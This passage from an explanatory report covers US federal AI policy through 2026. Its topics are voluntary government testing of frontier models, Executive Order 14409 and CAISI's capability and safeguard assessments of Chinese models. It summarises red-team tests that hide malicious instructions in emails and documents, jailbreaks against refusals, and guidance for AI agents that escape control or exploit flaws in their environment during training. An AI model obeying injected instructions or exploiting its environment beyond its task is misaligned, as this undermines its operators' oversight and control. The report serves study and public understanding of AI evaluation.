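# Light-touch federal AI regulation in the United States and government testing of frontier models

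## How federal AI policy came to combine few rules with model testing

The United States federal government takes a light-touch approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). It makes few binding rules specifically for AI and relies instead on existing law, companies' promises and their cooperation with government. Federal officials also ask the companies that build the most capable AI models to let them test those models before public release. So far, participation is voluntary. In July 2026, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, raised the question of whether Congress should keep relying on voluntary engagement or require testing of certain models before release.

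A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and their bills often cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic). The developer (the company that trains the model and decides on its release) can calculate that number before anyone tests the model. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains a definition that depends partly on what a model can do. It covers "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make chemical weapons. Applying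 that last condition with confidence requires some testing of the model.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, such as whether it can find a security flaw in software. Others examine how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to draw out harmful output or find other flaws. Testing what a model can do with its safeguards off is separate from testing what a user can get out of it with them on. Under the Biden order, a model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards.

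Pre-release testing is the evaluation of a model before it becomes available outside the developer. The developer may test the model alone, bring in an outside firm or give the model to a government office. The term covers both voluntary and required testing.

### Four meanings of "testing"

Debate on AI policy tends to run four arrangements together under the one word.

1. The government offers a test, and the developer may decline. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a Commerce Department office access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
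2. The law requires a test. One bill in the House of Representatives, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, as the Congressional Research Service notes.
3. The law requires disclosure of results. Biden's order instructed the Commerce Department to make developers of dual-use foundation models report what their red-team tests had found, in the summary by the legislative tracker LegisTrack.
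4. Release depends on the result. A drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, drew that comparison for AI models in May 2026, as reported in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026).

A law can require developers to test a model but still let them decide whether to release it, and it can require disclosure without requiring a test. Accounts of the Biden order differ on whether it required tests. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that developers had to conduct safety tests and disclose the results to the government. LegisTrack's summary describes only a duty to report, under which a developer that had run few tests would have had little to disclose. Neither account mentions any power to stop a release.

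In the spring of 2026, while Hassett was talking about drug approval, some of his colleagues wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued that June, set up a voluntary review and ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

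### From company pledges to CAISI

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised internal and external security testing of their systems before release, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from ANSI, the American standards body. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that some of the commitments also provided for third-party oversight of commercial AI systems. Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action" and announced that an executive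 order was on its way.

Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. This one committed the White House to finding ways to "test, understand, and mitigate risks from these systems before they are put to use", and its strictest requirement was the reporting duty for developers. The administration also founded the US AI Safety Institute that year within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

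The institute's own testing was voluntary from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after public release, under agreements with NIST. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company. A later national security framework from the Biden White House directed the Commerce Department to lead "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing", as quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. Developers could therefore refuse a government test under Biden, but the order required them to disclose the results of their own tests.

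Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He called its reporting requirement too burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance argued in a speech in Paris a few weeks later that success in AI would come from building it and not from worrying about its dangers. The revocation ended compulsory disclosure, but the institute and the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place.

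On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The duties listed in the statement include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The next day, Paulo Carvao (2025), in *Safety Secure Innovation*, called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he wanted CAISI to hold AI systems to national security standards and also wanted to free innovators from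 them.

The contradiction was smaller in practice than it sounded. A year later, Tom's Hardware judged that the centre's core work had stayed largely the same. But the idea of risk had narrowed. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model's behaviour fits human values, towards AI security, which focuses on cyberattacks and other outside threats.

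### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its whole approach to AI in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Under the first policy heading, "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", the White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directed the president's budget office to work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden, in case any rested on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation. Agencies with AI funding to award were to consider how heavily a state regulated the technology, although the White House added that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown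 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes this as a clear deregulatory stance.

In a later section of the same chapter, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the White House said rigorous evaluations could be "a critical tool in defining and measuring AI reliability and performance in regulated industries". It wanted regulators, over time, to "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law". The practical steps are modest: guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, money for testbeds, and meetings hosted by CAISI at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods.

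The most important clause for frontier models is in the last chapter, on diplomacy and security. It calls for the government, led by CAISI, to "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". The White House gave two reasons. First, the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", above all in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Second, because American developers lead the field, the dangers in their models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The second reason applies even if nobody intends to restrict the model, because testing it gives the government early knowledge of a foreign threat.

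Light regulation and model testing are compatible in the Plan because none of its evaluations has consequences for a model's release. The Plan calls for evaluation "in partnership" with developers, which presupposes that they are willing. In a passage on open models, which anyone may download and modify, the White House also wrote that the decision whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". Testing could still lead to regulation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Its *National Security and the AI Action Plan* observed that CAISI cannot issue regulations, but that its findings could prompt other bodies to do so if the findings revealed risks that existing regulators already cover.

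Over the following months the administration pushed hardest for fewer rules. At the end of 2025 Trump signed an order against states that kept their own AI laws, then proposed a national framework to replace state laws with a single federal rule. *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026) describes the framework as vague about how the government should regulate AI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

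On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. The model's skill at hacking came from its strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several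 flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

These were a company's claims about its own product. The three examples have some support, since Anthropic could report that fixes were already in place. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, calls the announcement "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" and lists among them 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser.

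Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before anyone else had a comparable tool. That same Tuesday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting in Washington about the risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). That Friday, Hassett said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said instead that it was holding the model back because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It confirmed that it had been talking to US officials about what the model could do.

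This moved an administration that had spent a year removing rules because the danger fell within national security, where Lutnick and the Action Plan had already accepted testing. The repealed Biden order had included "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" in its definition of a dangerous model. Time was also short. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and by 5 May Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. Defenders get a head start only if someone learns of a new capability before release, and the reporting duty through which the government might have learned of one had ended in January 2025.

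The government was also relying on a company with which it was in open conflict. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The two sides were in court when White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the meeting.

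Mythos was probably not the only cause. One of the two sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that work on a related framework, for testing AI systems before governments use them, had begun before Mythos appeared. Observers disagree about how much the administration's policy changed. CIO Dive called the June order a striking about-face, Urwin called it a modest shift, and the Congressional Research Service saw it as broadly continuing existing federal policy. The last view best describes developers' legal duties, because the government expanded its offer to test models but did not require developers to accept.

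There are now three positions on what should come next. The administration wants testing to stay voluntary. Others want Congress to pass a law that gives the federal evaluator a permanent mandate, which it still lacks, but places few duties on developers. Those who want the strictest policy would require developers to have their models tested before release, whether or not release depends on the results.

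## What federal evaluators do and what they have found

All three positions assume that federal employees already test AI models, and most of the public record of that testing comes from CAISI. By October 2026 the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI, but nearly all of its published tests carry the older name. Its duties barely changed. According to NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, they include making voluntary agreements, running unclassified evaluations, testing foreign models, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and arguing abroad against foreign rules that would burden American technology.

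### Agreements with developers

CAISI needs a developer's consent to test an American model before release, because it has no legal power to demand the model. OpenAI and Anthropic gave that consent in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, a document that sets out how two parties intend to work together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda as a framework for access to the companies' major new models. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have withheld a model without breaking the law.

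Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, a month after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements allow evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, joint research, and testing in classified environments. CAISI renegotiated the older agreements to match its instructions from Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation.

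In the same announcement, NIST said CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on advanced models not yet released. The figure shows that the office is active, but it is hard to interpret because it combines tests before and after release, and NIST did not say how many models or companies it covers. The evaluations might also differ greatly in length and depth.

### How CAISI tests a model

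Once an agreement is in place, evaluators need access to the models. For comparisons published in July 2026, CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it did not need copies on its own machines. NIST says developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. When safeguards make a model refuse a request, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got around them.

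CAISI does not always disable both system-level and model-level safeguards when it tests a model. System-level safeguards, such as a separate program that blocks requests about weapons, sit outside the model. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the model. In its July 2026 comparisons, CAISI disabled only the system-level safeguards on the American models, so its scores may slightly understate what those models can do.

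CAISI's mandate directs it toward the risks of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but few people in a measurement agency know how to build a weapon or defend a power grid. It gets that expertise from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 and still chairs. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies had joined by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members develop tests and carry out red-teaming together, and their work also covers nuclear security and conventional military capabilities. Their specialists may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly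 send feedback through the taskforce.

Some of this testing has to be secret, since an answer key for questions about nuclear weapons would itself be dangerous. CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, although its newer agreements also provide for classified ones. The June 2026 executive order assigned three other agencies, the NSA, the Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to design a classified test of cyber capabilities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had by then lost a third of its staff.

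CAISI also gets tests from private companies. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. The answers have both peaceful and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. They did not refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

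A test run is mostly automatic. For a knowledge test, software gives the model questions and scores its answers. For a hacking or programming task, the model works as an agent, which means it can run commands, read the output and choose its next step until it finishes or uses up a fixed budget. Staff then run other models on the same tasks for comparison, because a score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing whether last year's best model scored 10% or 60%. They share the results with the developer and other agencies, and sometimes with the public.

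### A worked example: GLM-5.2

The most detailed recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make it work). CAISI therefore needed no agreement with Z.ai and downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It ran the model on its own cloud servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had reported.

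CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models (Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks, or standardised tests, to measure capability:

- Two covered hacking. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for up to 16 achievements, which range from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code. In CTF-Archive, the model solves security puzzles by breaking into practice systems.
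- Two covered software engineering. SWE-Bench Verified asks the model to fix 489 real problems in public code. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, asks it to rewrite a working tool in another programming language.
- The other five covered science and mathematics.

CAISI capped the effort on each task. For instance, it limited each ExploitBench run to 300 messages from the model. The table gives percentage scores on six of the nine benchmarks, with standard errors of at most 4.5 points.

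| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

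The four models score almost the same in science and mathematics, partly because these tests have become too easy to separate them. They differ more in hacking and on the private software test. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software benchmark and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had claimed its model fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had created and that GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training. A model can do well on a public test because the answers were in its training data, so private tests are one of the more useful things a government evaluator can offer.

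To turn many scores into one, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points stronger would have about a 91% chance at the same task. The method can compare models that were given partly different tests. However, it reduces many skills to a single number, though CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking.

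GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model six months older, on the overall scale. On the hacking scale, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

CAISI also tested security and safeguards, this time using the public versions of the American models. In one test, it hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether they could hijack a model working as an office assistant. CAISI tried 31 public attacks against GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It had more success with attacks that an automated system tailored to the model, though GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did.

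GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals). But it never refused to build a working attack when the request was presented as a technical task with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

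### What the GLM-5.2 tests cannot show

CAISI tested the safeguards on GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, not on a version retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Anyone who downloads the model can retrain it that way, so CAISI calls its safeguard findings a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. For an open-weight model, capability scores are a better guide to danger than safeguard results.

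Those scores cover only part of the danger. ExploitBench tests a single piece of software and gives the model a known flaw to start from, so it does not measure whether the model can find new ones. In biology, CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer could be rated as dangerous as a real recipe. CAISI also ran the model on its own servers, and users of Z.ai's online service might get different results, particularly on safeguards.

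Small differences in set-up can also change a score. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026 by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had put it at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference does not affect the ranking, but the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold set at 23%.

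### Kimi K3 and the other Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. The two institutes published their results between those dates, before anyone could download the model. The model's hosting set-up limited them to a selection of hacking tests, and they called the assessment preliminary.

UK AISI and CAISI added a more realistic test called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models from earlier tests did so in six and seven of ten. From that single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small,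 poorly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it a way in. They also noted that the simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route through.

ExploitBench showed a sharper difference. The best models ran an attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, well above GLM-5.2, so a single average can hide whether a model is able to complete the most dangerous step.

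Earlier reports had a wider scope. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship. In NIST's announcement of the results, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was heavily censored in Chinese but only lightly in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

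The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments contain no results on censorship, although the AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study it. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick about the omission. Khanna (2026) argued that it left a critical gap in what the government knows about Chinese propaganda.

Publication of test results has been uneven for longer than that. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, "only for the results to languish internally".

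### What is public about American models

These five assessments all concern Chinese models. Much of what CAISI has published about recent American models appears in the same documents as a basis for comparison. For example, CAISI reports there that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with its outer safeguards off, and that the best American models nearly complete a simulated attack on a company. These findings are important, but CAISI does not give the American models the fuller treatment that GLM-5.2 received, such as a discussion of the developer's own claims. The findings also do not show what CAISI told a developer before release or what the developer changed as a result.

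The clearest public example of a test producing a concrete result is CAISI's work with OpenAI in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI, which had already worked with CAISI for more than a year on cyber, chemical and biological tests, said the aim was to learn how a company and an outside evaluator could find and fix vulnerabilities in such systems. The work uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported from OpenAI's account. A voluntary arrangement suits this kind of exercise because the company wants its product to be secure and gains from free expert help. The example is weaker evidence of what would happen if CAISI found a danger that the company could remove only by delaying a profitable model.

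In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still came out in July, so the pause seems not to have applied fully to Chinese models, or not immediately.

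CAISI published guidance on testing models in October and November, but the public learned little about how particular models had done. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* slightly overstated this when it said that by November the centre had "stopped publishing its research". On 16 October CAISI joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices advise companies to restrict what an agent can reach, be able to shut it down quickly, and expect it to often find and exploit mistakes in its surroundings. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do.

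### NIST's other testing programme

In July 2026 NIST also opened the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, separately from CAISI's work. Any developer who accepts the rules may submit a model, which NIST scores on secret data so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

The first tasks in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* test how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participants learn how their model compares with others on the same data. AITE therefore measures how well a model does useful work, and a low score is mainly a reason to improve the model or buy a different one. CAISI tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, so a high score is a cause for concern. A developer could do very well in AITE without showing anything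 about its model's security.

### Resources and powers

CAISI does all this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP, which calls it "tiny" and reports staff departures. CAISI has had no permanent director since July 2026. Its budget also has to cover more than testing frontier models. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the spread of AI through the economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

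The office also has no permanent mandate from Congress, though several bills would give it one, so a commerce secretary can reshape it without a vote in Congress. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it in 2025, but it stayed inside NIST (NIST, 2025).

CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and it cannot choose which version it receives or insist on enough time to test it. If it finds an alarming problem, it cannot delay the release or order the developer to fix it. The May 2026 agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can tell the developer and warn other agencies, and it can tell the public if its superiors agree.

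AP contrasts this with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards that reflect them. No similar process turns CAISI's findings into binding rules. Transformer concludes that American vetting has "little influence over real outcomes", although the ChatGPT Agent case shows that it has some influence.

The government has more leverage as a customer. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it. An agency that dislikes the results can decline to buy the model, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

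## The case for voluntary testing, and how the 2026 scheme works

The Trump administration wants developers to submit their models by choice, and it does not treat CAISI's lack of legal power as a problem to fix. In 2026 it extended that approach with an executive order on testing, an agreement with six companies about their internal controls, and a task force that will recommend what the government should do next.

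### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It binds federal officials and places no duties on developers. Much of it concerns defence against hackers. Trump told the Treasury Department to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also wanted CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The testing scheme in section 3 has the same purpose (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026). Officials want to learn early which models are good at hacking and give defenders time with those models before attackers get anything similar.

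Clause (a) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, and keeps foreign governments from learning which skills worry American officials most. But it also prevents developers from working out in advance whether a model will be covered, as they could if the threshold were an amount of training compute.

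The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model is covered. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order names NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as a body to consult on the scheme's design, but not on whether a model is covered. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

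Clause (b) describes what a developer may choose to do:

- It may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
- It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft, including by its own staff.
- It may work with the government to choose those trusted partners, which get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

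Under the order, the 30-day window closes when the developer gives the model to its partners. Accounts of the scheme often describe the window as closing at public release, which comes later. The order sets no minimum time between the two. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government two days would still meet the order's terms.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so officials cannot use the section to hold a model back. But Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials keep the powers they have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. These limits matter because the administration has been willing to use stronger means. The Congressional Research Service cites the administration's decision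 to require Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but does not name the legal power used.

### One model's path through the scheme

A hypothetical American company is training a model called Kestrel, which it hopes to start selling in late May. In March, the company's own tests suggest that Kestrel is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The company asks the government to determine whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model. Testers run the classified benchmark, Kestrel scores above the threshold, and the NSA director designates it a covered frontier model.

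On 1 April the company gives officials access to Kestrel. The officials spend the month finding out what it can do, and they and the company draw up a list of partners, perhaps a large bank, a power company and the maker of a widely used operating system. The partners receive Kestrel on 1 May and use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Three weeks later the company puts it on sale.

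If the testers discover on 20 April that Kestrel can shut down a regional power grid, they can warn the company, alert the grid's operators and ask for a delay. If the company declines, section 3 gives them no further options. The company could have skipped the process in March without breaking any rule. And if Kestrel had been mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens, it would never have become a covered frontier model, because the benchmark in the order measures only cyber capabilities. Any government test of its biology skills would have depended on a separate agreement with CAISI.

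### From talk of drug-style approval to an unpublished framework

In May officials were still divided between Hassett's drug-style approval and early access without any power to block. The White House abandoned a first signing of the order, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text Trump signed in June followed the weaker option, and clause (c) rules out, almost word for word, the kind of approval Hassett had suggested. The public record does not show how close the stricter plan came to adoption.

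The order left most practical details to a framework that officials had to write by 1 August. On Monday 3 August, an official said it was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not, but the White House would not publish it, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials also did not say when companies would start using it, Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The order does not require this secrecy, since it classifies only the benchmarking process.

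Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. The best summary is Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. She reports that the framework covers closed-source models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would run the review together, keeping the model in a high-security environment and logging access to it in detail. The company's own employees would have limited access during the review.

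Companies are reportedly supposed to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, although the order refers to models "under development". Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive. But by then the company has a launch date and less time to fix anything, and it may have been using the model internally for months.

Open-weight models also seem to fall outside the framework. Officials can download a Chinese open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then attackers can download it too. Some American makers of open models dislike being left out because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

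In early September the legal group Protect Democracy was suing federal agencies over the scheme's secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the group's allegation that the scheme could hide corruption. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished, that the government did not have to release results, and that companies did not have to say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said his company had submitted its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

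Days later the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* still called for published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The White House does not appear to have released the framework since.

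### The White House Accord

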